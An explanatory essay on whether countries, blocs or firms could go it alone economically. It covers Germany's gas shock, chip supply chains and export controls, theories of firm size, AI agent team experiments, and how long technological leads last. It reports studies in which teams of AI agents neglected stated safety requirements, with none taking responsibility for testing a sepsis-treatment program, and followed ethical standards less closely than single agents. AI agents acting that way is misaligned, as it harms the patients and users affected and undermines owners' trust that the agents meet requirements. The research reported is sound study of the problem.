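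Russia cut its gas deliveries to Germany sharply in June 2022 and stopped them through the main pipeline at the end of August. Germany used about 20% less gas between July 2022 and March 2023 than in earlier years, according to *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023). Industry cut its use by 26% and households by 17%. German output still rose by nearly 2% over 2022 as a whole, but it fell by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated.

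German production of energy-intensive goods such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20%, but the damage didn't spread through the rest of industry because factories could import products that had become too expensive to make in Germany. Brookings' *The power of substitution* (2023), a summary of the research, also credits the design of the government's aid payments, which were based on past gas use, so anyone who used less kept the savings.

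Moll and colleagues accept that these growth figures don't directly test the forecasts, which compared Germany with and without Russian gas. But if losing the gas had cut output by 12%, the economy would otherwise have grown by roughly 12%, which is implausible. Output figures also understate how much poorer people felt. German real wages fell by more in 2022 than in any other year since records began in 1950, as prices rose much faster than pay.

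Germany also lost only one supplier. It bought gas from others, some of it delivered through terminals in the Netherlands, Belgium and France. Its experience is good evidence that a trading country can survive losing an important supplier, but weak evidence that a country could manage without any, because buying from other suppliers was such a large part of Germany's adjustment.

### How scarcity turns into a shortage

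The German forecasts differed so much because they were based on different assumptions about substitution. If a factory can't use anything in place of gas, 20% less gas means 20% less output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can replace one input with others. At a σ of 0.05, a 10% rise in the price of gas relative to other inputs leads firms to use only 0.5% less gas relative to those inputs. Yet Moll and colleagues calculate that even this little flexibility reduces the loss of output from 20% to 2.7%.

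We can extend their calculation to larger cuts. If an input accounts for 1% of costs and a country keeps a fraction g of its supply, output as a fraction of its former level is

(0.01 × g^(−r) + 0.99)^(−1/r), where r = 1/σ − 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if supply falls by 20% | By 50% | By 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitutes) | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 36% | 87% |
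| 0.1 | 0.7% | 18% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1% | 8% |

A little flexibility helps a lot in a moderate shortage but is almost useless in a severe one, because firms first give up the uses of an input that matter least and then have to stop work they can't do any other way. Germany was in the 20% column. A country that lost its only source of an essential part would be in the last column or beyond it.

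The economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi built models of how such shortages spread through a network of industries. A simple rule estimates the fall in output by multiplying an input's share of costs by the percentage lost, so losing 90% of an input that makes up 1% of costs would reduce output by 0.9%. This is accurate only for small losses, because as the input becomes scarcer, its price rises, it takes up a larger share of costs, and each further loss reduces output more. Bachmann and colleagues used one of these models for Germany and estimated a loss of under 1%, because they expected energy's share of spending to rise only moderately.

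Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare note that a sudden end to trade would be most expensive at first, because workers and machines take time to move to new industries. Estimates of ε based on years of trade data are therefore too high for the first months of isolation. They may also be too high for the last few imports a country gives up, which are likely to be the hardest to replace.

### Ideas and the size of the market

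A country that makes up for its lost imports may still fall behind if it learns more slowly. If isolation reduced annual growth from 3% to 2%, the country would be about 25% poorer after thirty years than if it had kept trading, a loss many times the 1.4% from the formula. Hanson's argument was mainly about this kind of loss, because he thinks specialists improve their work faster when they belong to a large connected economy.

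The evidence on trade and innovation is mixed. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare cite research finding that competition from Chinese imports led European firms to innovate more, and other research finding that American firms innovated less. Their evidence on investment is firmer. Countries import many of their machines, so trade makes it cheaper to build up physical capital. In one model, including this effect raised the estimated gains from cheaper trade by 23%.

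Isolation also shrinks the market that pays for research. If a new chip-making process costs $20 billion to develop and the world buys a billion chips, development adds $20 to the cost of each chip, compared with $80 if a country develops the process for itself and sells only 250 million chips at home. Some of the models behind the formula include such fixed costs, but they leave out the possibility that a country's market becomes too small to justify developing the process at all.

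Ideas can still cross a closed border. The Dutch told the Japanese about many Western inventions before 1859, but Japan put few of them to use. Its workshops made iron in small batches by methods that Europeans had used in the fifteenth century. Written knowledge was not enough without the machines, skilled workers and foreign competitors that came with trade. A modern country could learn much more from the internet than Japan did from the Dutch, but engineers often never write down the most valuable industrial knowledge.

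### Who makes an advanced chip

Advanced computer chips combine all of these problems. They account for a small share of countries' spending, but they have no substitute, and no country can make them alone.

| Step | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Designing the chip | Nvidia and other American firms, often using technology from the British firm Arm |
| Software for designing it | Synopsys and Cadence (United States), Siemens (Germany) |
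| Silicon wafers and light-sensitive coatings | Mostly Japanese firms |
| Machines that print the finest patterns | ASML (Netherlands), with mirrors and lasers from Germany and light sources from California |
| Machines that deposit, etch and inspect layers | American and Japanese firms |
| Making the processor | TSMC (Taiwan), with Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (United States) far behind |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
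| Joining processor and memory in one package | Mostly TSMC in Taiwan |

The printing machines are the hardest to replace. ASML's best ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose wavelength is short enough to draw features a few dozen atoms wide. A laser produces the light by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Ordinary lenses would absorb this light, so the German firm Zeiss makes extremely smooth mirrors to direct it. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but the first chips made with these machines didn't reach customers until 2019.

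In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, estimated that making every major region self-sufficient in chips would take an initial investment of at least $1 trillion and raise chip prices by 35% to 65%. The association was lobbying for government support at the time, but even its total is about what companies now spend on AI infrastructure in a year, so a rich country could afford it.

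Money can't easily replace the time and knowledge needed to make chips. TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began full production there at the end of 2024. It took this long even though the company already knew how to make the chips and could import every machine it needed. It also had to send early batches to Taiwan for packaging. A country without TSMC's engineers or ASML's machines would have to develop its own expertise and machines before it could start on such a factory.

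A bloc would be in a much better position than any one country. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands together control every step in the table. They would still need some raw materials from China, which refines about 90% of the world's rare earth metals and produces nearly all the gallium. When China restricted exports of rare earth magnets in 2025, some car factories elsewhere had to stop work. But other countries know how to refine these metals and could build plants within a few years, whereas nobody outside ASML's network of suppliers has yet matched its EUV machines.

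### What export controls have done to China's chip industry

China already has to do without some foreign chip technology. In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Netherlands and Japan added their own restrictions in 2023. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China an EUV machine.

The Chinese company SMIC made better chips with older machines by printing the same layer several times. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an SMIC processor that roughly matched TSMC's 2018 standard. At the end of 2025 Huawei had a phone chip that came close to TSMC's 2020 standard, but by then TSMC was starting production two generations further on. China had kept improving but remained about five years behind.

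Doing without the best machines is also expensive. The Financial Times reported in early 2024 that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC for comparable chips, and that the share of its chips that worked was less than a third of TSMC's. These costs are many times the loss in the autarky formula, but they apply to one industry. A phone maker can pay an extra 50% for a processor and still sell the phone, but these costs are a much bigger problem for an AI company that needs hundreds of thousands of processors.

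Chinese firms relied partly on foreign suppliers even for the chips they designed themselves. Many of Huawei's AI processors contained South Korean memory that Huawei had stockpiled and parts that TSMC had made for an intermediary without knowing they would go to Huawei. China also spent about $50 billion on chip-making equipment in 2024, more than 40% of the world total, and bought much of it abroad. Its progress therefore shows what a country can do without the best foreign equipment when it can still buy the next best.

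The controls have clearly reduced China's computing power, but their effect on the quality of its AI is less clear. China has received far less computing power than the United States, yet its best models are only months behind, partly because training methods spread quickly. The shortage may matter more when companies need chips to run millions of AI workers as well as to train a few models.

The controls' share of the shortage is hard to estimate because both governments have changed their policies. In December 2025 the American government said it would let Nvidia sell China a powerful chip called the H200, while Chinese officials were pressing companies to buy domestic ones. The controls have probably also helped China's equipment makers. Before 2022, Chinese chipmakers had little reason to risk using unproven local machines when they could buy better ones from abroad.

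China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype early that year. It could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, China will have taken about five years to get from a prototype to working chips, compared with eighteen for ASML, which had no existing machine to copy.

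### Whether AI could rebuild the missing steps

AI could help most with the intellectual parts of this work. It could design optical systems, write control software, search old patents and work out why a batch of chips had failed. It could also replace experienced engineers, who are scarce. Lacking their knowledge has been one of the main barriers to newcomers. No AI has yet rebuilt a whole step of the chip supply chain, so any estimate of the time it would save is a guess.

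Physical tests would limit how quickly even a fast-thinking AI could get a new chipmaking process working. A wafer takes about three months to pass through an advanced factory. If engineers needed twelve rounds of changes, and each round depended on the results of the last, they would need about three years. Better simulations might halve the number of rounds, and engineers can test single steps in days. But people would also need time to polish the mirrors, build the clean rooms and make the equipment used to build the chipmaking machines.

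Suppose rebuilding EUV would take ten years without AI, six for research and design and four for construction and testing. An AI that did the research and design ten times as fast would reduce the total to 4.6 years. To get below four years, it would have to speed up the physical work as well, probably with robots. The country could run the AI on the chips it already owned, which would keep working for several years.

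Fast growth makes such a delay more serious. Davidson argued that a bloc could soon recover from a large fall in output if its economy was doubling every year or every week. That holds if the bloc can keep growing while it recovers. If it needs new chips to grow and has to wait 4.6 years for them, rivals whose output doubles every year would grow about 24-fold in the meantime, compared with about 15% at today's growth rates. A country that planned to leave the world economy would therefore do better to rebuild the missing steps first, while it could still buy the machines and hire the engineers.

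## What limits the size of one organisation, and whether AI lifts the limit

Even very large manufacturers buy most of their parts and materials from other firms, although no supplier could hold back a company that made everything it needed. Economists explain these purchases mainly by the cost of managing a large organisation, which AI might reduce.

### Where a firm stops growing

The economist Ronald Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, first asked why firms exist. If prices can direct production, every potter could work as an independent trader, renting a wheel by the hour, buying clay each morning and selling unfired pots to whoever owned a kiln. The Lancashire cotton industry came close to this, since a weaver could rent power and floor space and get looms and yarn on credit. But finding prices and agreeing a contract for every exchange takes time. A buyer who needs help for months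 also can't say in advance exactly what he will want. Employment avoids both problems because the worker accepts a wage and agrees to follow the employer's directions within certain limits, so they can settle the details later.

Coase then asked why one big firm doesn't take over all production. He answered that extra activities become harder to organise as a firm grows. Managers with more to oversee make more mistakes and use people and machines less well, especially when the firm works in many places or does very different things. A large firm may also have to pay people more, because some prefer working in a small one. A firm therefore grows until organising one more job inside the firm costs as much as buying it from someone else.

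Suppose a pottery company spends 10 coins on finding a supplier and agreeing a contract for each job it buys in. Managing a job inside the company costs 0.1 coins for the first job, 0.2 for the second, and so on. The hundredth costs 10 coins, so the company does a hundred jobs itself and buys in the rest.

### Knowledge that doesn't reach head office

Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) gave a more specific reason why central managers make mistakes. Hayek was answering economists who thought that a planning board with enough information could run a whole economy. He argued that much of what the board would need to know is local and temporary, such as which lorry is about to drive home half empty or which warehouse has stock to spare. The person on the spot knows these facts but may not be able to explain them, and the facts may change before a report reaches the board.

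Hayek pointed out that prices let people act on facts they don't know. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without knowing about the mine. Departments of a company usually don't charge one another market prices, so head office has to collect the facts some other way or let local managers decide. Hayek's argument is therefore a stronger objection to central decision-making than to large firms, since a company can own a thousand shops and let each manager choose the stock.

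### The best size for a team

Becker and Murphy (1994) argue in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* that in modern economies, the cost of coordinating specialists usually limits specialisation more than the size of the market, the limit Adam Smith emphasised. Most children's doctors, for example, don't specialise in a single disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several specialists. Coordination gets harder as a team grows. Each member gets a smaller share of the result and so has more reason to shirk. Members can also demand more money by threatening to stop work that others depend on, and misunderstandings become more common.

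In Becker and Murphy's model, output per worker is the gain from specialising minus the cost of coordinating. A simple version with invented numbers is

Output per worker = 10√n − cn

where n is the number of people in the team and c is the coordination cost that each extra person adds for every worker. One more person raises the first term by about 5/√n and the second by c. Output per worker is highest when these are equal, which gives n = 25/c².

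| Coordination cost (c) | Best team size | Output per worker | Output of the whole team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 625 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 0.25 | 400 | 100 | 40,000 |
| 0.05 | 10,000 | 500 | 5,000,000 |

In this example, halving the coordination cost c from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the best team size from 100 to 400 and doubles output per worker. But a team that grew to 400 while c stayed at 0.5 would produce nothing, because coordination would use up the whole gain from specialising. The best team would include all 8 billion people only if c fell almost 9,000-fold from 0.5.

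More knowledge has a similar effect. If it doubled the gain from specialising, to 20√n, the best size when c is 0.5 would also rise to 400. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why specialisation has grown with knowledge. Probably no more than 15% of physicians specialised in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% of American physicians when Becker and Murphy were writing.

A team in this model can include many firms, such as a car maker and all its suppliers. Lower coordination costs make teams larger, but whether firms also grow depends on Coase's comparison between the cost of managing work inside a firm and the cost of buying it from others. Becker and Murphy note that firms in the communist economies of eastern Europe, where markets worked badly, were large and made far more of their own inputs than firms in market economies.

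### Moving local knowledge to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI could weaken both Hayek's limit and the limit on what managers can keep track of. A model can learn skills that experienced workers never wrote down by training on records of those workers. A distant executive can learn from sales data which customers always buy peppermint ice cream. AI can also read hundreds of pages at once and search much larger archives for relevant facts, so one office can take account of far more information.

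Their model is about who should own a business's assets. In a chain of cafés, a manager who owns her café has a strong reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she would still profit from knowing it if she fell out with the chain. If the chain owns the café, she has less reason to learn this, but head office can coordinate the branches. In the model, local ownership is better while the knowledge exists only in her head, because head office can't use the café without her. Once AI can copy the knowledge, head office can own both the knowledge and the café.

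Whether it should depends on how much coordination adds. Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, and let α be the share of the uncoordinated value that a manager could still get without head office. If there are N similar cafés and head office can keep track of K of them, central ownership is sure to produce more in the model when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

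For 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, λ has to exceed 12 if head office can keep track of only ten cafés, 2.4 if it can keep track of fifty, and 1.2 if it can keep track of all of them.

In this calculation, only head office gets the extra processing power, but a café owner can use AI too. It might give her the purchasing and accounting skills she once needed the chain for. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that copying head office's knowledge could make independent cafés practical where they weren't before. They still expect central control to have the advantage when branches depend heavily on one another.

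They also list forces that could keep decisions local. People are still better at some physical and social tasks, and at rare cases with little training data. Distance would matter even to a perfect AI. A rover on Mars has to act for itself because a signal from Earth takes minutes to arrive. Competition law, privacy rules and professional licences can prevent central control, and people may want a human judge or pilot however good the machines are.

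In slides for a talk with the same title, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) reply that human advantages would disappear if AI became as capable as they assume, and that the laws of physics would allow an economy far more centralised than today's. They treat legal limits as a question of politics more than economics. Those limits are just as strong either way, because a government can block a merger however efficient the merged company would be.

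Early evidence on whether AI could lift the limit comes mostly from older information technology. In the 1980s, the headquarters of the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a program to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each shop stocked. The four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have also tended to grow, mainly in sales rather than staff.

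The two chains are good examples of a head office taking over local decisions. The figures on concentration are weaker evidence, because large American firms were gaining share decades before they had computers, and a firm can gain share while leaving decisions to its branches. In the most direct test of AI that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention, a language model ran a small shop for Anthropic, made some absurd choices and failed to turn a profit.

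### Fifty thousand chess players against one

People also can't copy skills from one mind to another, and Yudkowsky thinks this is a major reason large groups work so inefficiently. His example is a chess game that world champion Garry Kasparov played over the internet in 1999. More than 50,000 people joined the opposing team at some point, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars coordinated them, and a fifth master gave advice. The team played far better than its best member could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

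The human players had to explain their ideas in words. A team of AIs could have copied the best player's skill to every member. An AI that had analysed a position could also have copied its exact internal state to a hundred others, each of which would have explored a different continuation.

The game is weaker evidence than it first appears. Yudkowsky later added a note that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, while the team could not see his thoughts, and he accepts that this weakens the example substantially. Majority voting is also an unusual way to organise experts, since few companies would let thousands of beginners outvote their best engineers.

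Yudkowsky also argues that science has not sped up nearly as much as the number of scientists has grown. If the causes are human ones, such as bureaucracy, slow training and poor communication, AIs could avoid many of them. But if discoveries have to come in order, each building on the last, a million copies of an AI would run into the same problem as a million scientists. He notes that Intel has not doubled its research staff to produce new chips twice as fast, which suggests that discoveries do have to come in order, at least in that industry. He thinks the human causes matter more overall, though he says the sociology of science isn't really his field.

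Copying AI workers would change the reason for having large teams. In Becker and Murphy's model, people specialise because skills take time to learn. If one copy of an AI learned a skill, the rest could have it immediately, so a single company could have an expert in every subject without hiring or trading for one. This would remove one of Hanson's reasons for thinking a project must depend on outsiders. The company would still need outsiders' machines and materials, and would have to get its copies to work together.

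### How well teams of AI agents work

Recent experiments suggest that copies of the same AI can coordinate badly. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams whose members all ran on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, because catching that many cases in the test would have cost at least $1,445 per patient.

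Programs written by a team of one manager and eight coders caught fewer cases than those written by a single agent. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for the other two. In a second task, which was to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. More capable models therefore didn't consistently make safer teams.

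In the sepsis task, the main cause was that nobody took responsibility for the whole program. Team members tended to stick to their own parts and were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, notice that it was missing cases and try to fix it. These differences explained 84% of the gap, but they explained the news task's gap less well. Group chats and reviews of one another's work didn't reliably help. The most effective remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and put one coder in charge of meeting them, with the power to change anyone's code. This usually brought teams close to the level of a single agent.

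The lower safety scores came with lower costs, so the experiment doesn't show that teams get less done. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, teams of agents were more effective than single agents but followed ethical standards less closely. If an owner can't trust a team to balance two goals the way a single agent would, the owner still faces a coordination cost, even though no agent is shirking for its own benefit.

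Copies can also all make the same choice when they would do better to split up. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that had all received the same warning kept avoiding a road even though it was less crowded. Of the 240 human participants, 129 had an average time of under an hour, but none of the agents did. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that left shared capacity unused. In two models, agents wasted less capacity when each received a different number than when they all received the same one. An organisation running thousands of copies could easily give them different numbers once it noticed the problem.

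Larger teams may also make worse use of their experts. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* reports that AI agents tend to average expert and non-expert opinions instead of giving the expert more weight, and do so more in larger teams. Averaging makes it harder for a hostile member to mislead the team, but adding members can then make the team's answers worse.

### If buying becomes cheaper too

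Coase pointed out that most inventions change the cost of buying from other firms as well as the cost of managing work internally. The telephone made it easier to run distant branches, but it also made it easier to deal with other firms. If it had reduced the cost of buying by more than the cost of managing, firms would have become smaller. AI could make firms smaller in this way, since an agent can compare thousands of suppliers, draft a contract and check the work when it arrives.

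The pottery company from earlier shows how much the balance matters:

| Effect of AI | Cost of managing the hundredth job | Cost of arranging a purchase | Jobs the company does itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 coins | 10 coins | 100 |
| Halves the cost of managing | 5 coins | 10 coins | 200 |
| Halves both costs | 5 coins | 5 coins | 100 |
| Halves the cost of managing and cuts the cost of buying by three-quarters | 5 coins | 2.5 coins | 50 |

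AI may also let small firms do work that used to need specialist staff. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson quote a founder of the start-up Gamma, whose head of marketing used a language model to analyse thousands of customer interactions. They present such start-ups as evidence of centralisation, but a small company that can manage without a research department can also compete better with a large one.

Buying would not become much cheaper if agents working for different people dealt with one another badly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups in which each user had a separate agent with a single agent that served everyone. In one of its four settings, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, separate agents achieved 30% of the best possible result when they could send messages and 7% when they couldn't.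 The single agent achieved 64%.

Larger groups did worse partly because many agents never acted. With another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 82% of agents acted in groups of four, but only 25% in groups of sixteen. The single coordinator also did better at managing a queue of software changes, booking urgent patients into a full clinic, and arranging group meals and trips.

These results favour central control, but separate agents did much better with better instructions. In the clinic, separate Opus 5 agents succeeded 70.5% of the time and the coordinator 84.3%. When the researchers told the separate agents to book urgent patients for the same day and act on information from relatives, their success rate rose to 95.3%. In the computing test, groups of four and eight Claude agents also beat the coordinator once they had a leader with instructions to rank jobs by value, but groups of sixteen did not.

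The computing test also left out prices. An agent with an urgent job couldn't pay another agent to wait, so the experiment compared a central planner with a group that had neither a planner nor a market. It is therefore weak evidence about how well AI agents would buy and sell. Hayek would have expected the group to struggle without prices to show which jobs mattered most.

Large groups of AI agents can work well on a shared goal. Paliskara and colleagues mention a result that OpenAI produced with many agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But a company that supplied itself with everything would also need agents that could run mines, power stations and chip factories, and Coase expected management costs to rise as a firm's activities became more varied.

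## How long technological leads last

Countries have usually taken decades to start using a major invention, although the delay has fallen from more than a century for spinning machines to about six years for the internet. Rivals that set out to copy a particular technology have often been faster. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and developers of open-weight AI models now match the best public models within months. The value of a lead depends on how much the leader can do before rivals catch up.

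### How long countries wait for new technology

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found an average of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. It also measured how much each country used a technology once it had arrived. For example, two countries might both get telephones in 1900, but one might install a line for every ten people and the other a line for every thousand.

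| Technology | Invented | Average wait before a country adopted it | Average use, compared with Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning machines | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 69 years | 72% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| The internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

The time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country has shortened most in poor countries, so new technologies now reach rich and poor countries at more similar times. But the gap in how much rich and poor countries use a technology is wider for recent inventions than for those of 200 years ago. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, technology accounts for about three-quarters of this widening, with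 late arrival a large part of the cause in the nineteenth century and lighter use the cause in the twentieth. Their averages for arrival and use are rough, because only 65% of the country-technology pairs had estimates that met their standards of plausibility and precision.

Followers catch up on any one technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that differences in use between countries shrank by about 4% a year, which would halve a gap in 17 years. If a newer technology arrives every decade or two, a follower can be catching up on all of them and still be behind overall.

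Mobile networks may be an exception. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data and found that countries got 4G networks after an average of two years, and that developing countries were ahead of rich ones on the paper's measure of use. But that measure counts everyone who lives within reach of a network, including people who can't afford to use it much.

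These figures record when people began to use a technology, and most countries bought their first telephones and computers from abroad. Learning to make them usually took longer, and some countries never did. The economist Wolfgang Keller reported in his survey *International Technology Diffusion* (2004) that foreign technology accounts for 90% or more of productivity growth in most countries. The share is much lower for the United States, which does a large part of the world's research. A leading country that stopped exchanging ideas would therefore lose something, but less than its followers would.

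### Britain tries to keep its machines

Parliament made it a crime in 1718 to recruit skilled British workers for foreign employers. It banned the export of tools for making wool and silk in 1750, and tools for making cotton and linen in 1774. By then a recruiter could go to prison for a year and pay a fine of £500 for each worker he had recruited.

People carried knowledge of British textile machinery abroad in their heads. Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed for New York in 1789 without drawings and without telling anyone his trade. A merchant in Rhode Island had already bought copies of English spinning machines but couldn't get them to work well. Slater rebuilt them from memory with local craftsmen, and by the end of 1790 they were spinning cotton by water power, 21 years after Richard Arkwright had patented the method in England. William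 Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium by 1799. The Boston merchant Francis Cabot Lowell toured British mills around 1811, memorised what he could of the power loom, and within a few years had a working version in Massachusetts.

The British Parliament let skilled workers emigrate freely from 1824 and lifted the last restrictions on exporting machinery in 1843. Smuggling had made the export restrictions hard to enforce, and machine-makers wanted to sell abroad.

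Yet Britain's share of world manufacturing grew fastest between 1800 and 1860, after its secrets had spread abroad. Around 1850 it still had more than half of the world's cotton spindles. It had experienced workers, cheap coal, and hundreds of firms that supplied and repaired one another's equipment, and no emigrant could take all of these with him. The United States didn't overtake Britain in manufacturing until late in the nineteenth century, about a hundred years after Slater arrived. The bans may have delayed foreign competitors by some years, but it is hard to say how many, because Britain would have had its other advantages without the bans.

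### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, had given Soviet agents a detailed description of its design in 1945, and at least two other people at his laboratory had passed on secrets. The American government published a technical history of the project within a week of bombing Hiroshima, and Soviet scientists soon had it in Russian. The explosions had also shown that a bomb would work, which was the most important thing to know.

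Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two in building an atomic bomb. It still had to find uranium and build reactors and processing plants, which took most of the four years between the first American and Soviet tests. Britain had helped to develop the American bomb, but a 1946 American law cut it off from further nuclear secrets. Britain also had a smaller economy, and it did not test its own bomb until 1952.

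American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. In July 1949, weeks before the first Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency judged mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

The American monopoly on atomic bombs is the nearest thing in modern history to a decisive strategic advantage, but the United States got surprisingly little from it after Japan surrendered. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened its hold on eastern Europe, and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The bombs may have deterred a Soviet attack on western Europe, though nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have attacked otherwise. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted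 to use the threat of war to make the Soviet Union accept international control. The US government never tried this, and it might not have worked, since the United States had only about 13 bombs in 1947 and none was ready for immediate use.

The American lead in the number of nuclear bombs lasted much longer than the American monopoly. The United States had about 170 bombs at the end of 1949, and the Soviet stockpile stayed smaller than the American one until the late 1970s. As with spinning machines, rivals learned to make the technology long before they had as much of it as the leader.

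### How far behind the best AI models are

Researchers usually measure the gap in AI by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days before each open-weight model's release a public closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier releases started with similar gaps, such as 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

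The gap looks larger in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the tests, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

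General tests don't show the same narrowing. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The estimates use different tests and models, so they can't show whether open-weight models have gained or lost ground.

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train their models for a test they have seen, on purpose or by accident. Kimi K3, the version before Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind at its release by Raschka's measure. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months behind in general and probably about six, because it did better on tests than in practical work.

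The gap between the leading closed developers is much smaller. In October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's general index, and Google's best model was the closest it had been to the front since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Open-weight models therefore trail a group of leading companies by three months, and no company in that group is that far ahead of all the others.

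Developers of closed models earn a lot from being slightly ahead. According to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, they received 96% of customer spending on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, between May and September 2025. By August 2026, eight of the ten most heavily used models there were open-weight, but these are much cheaper, so they bring in less money for the same use. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, argues that open models are always catching up because the best closed models keep gaining the ability to do more valuable tasks.

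A company may also have a model but lack the chips to run it. Kimi K3's trained parameters take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, lists a setup for running it with at least 64 AI chips. A company with a single server would have to use a much weaker model. Anyone can download the parameters on the day of release, but only those with enough chips can run millions of copies, and American companies own most of the world's AI chips.

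### How rivals catch up

Rivals learn a lot from what leaders publish. DeepSeek's R1 came out about four months after OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek published its method. Even when a leader gives no details, its success shows rivals which approach works, as the first nuclear explosions did.

Engineers also take what they know to new employers, as Slater did. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. xAI started in 2023 with researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other laboratories, and had a model close to the best within two years. California, where many of these companies are based, does not enforce most contracts that would stop employees from joining a competitor. A company can still sue a former employee for taking its files, but people who leave will remember which experiments failed.

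A third method is to train a model on a rival's answers, which is called distillation. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, records its answers and any reasoning it shows, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This avoids much of the work of discovering how to get good answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Mowshowitz thinks distillation clearly helped Moonshot's Kimi K3 but is not close to the whole explanation, since the company had also built a much larger model than before.

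Distillation works only while the leader lets outsiders use its model, and rivals can take apart a product only if someone sells it. A leader that stopped publishing, kept its staff and used its best AI only inside the company would block most of these methods, but it would lose nearly all its income from customers.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

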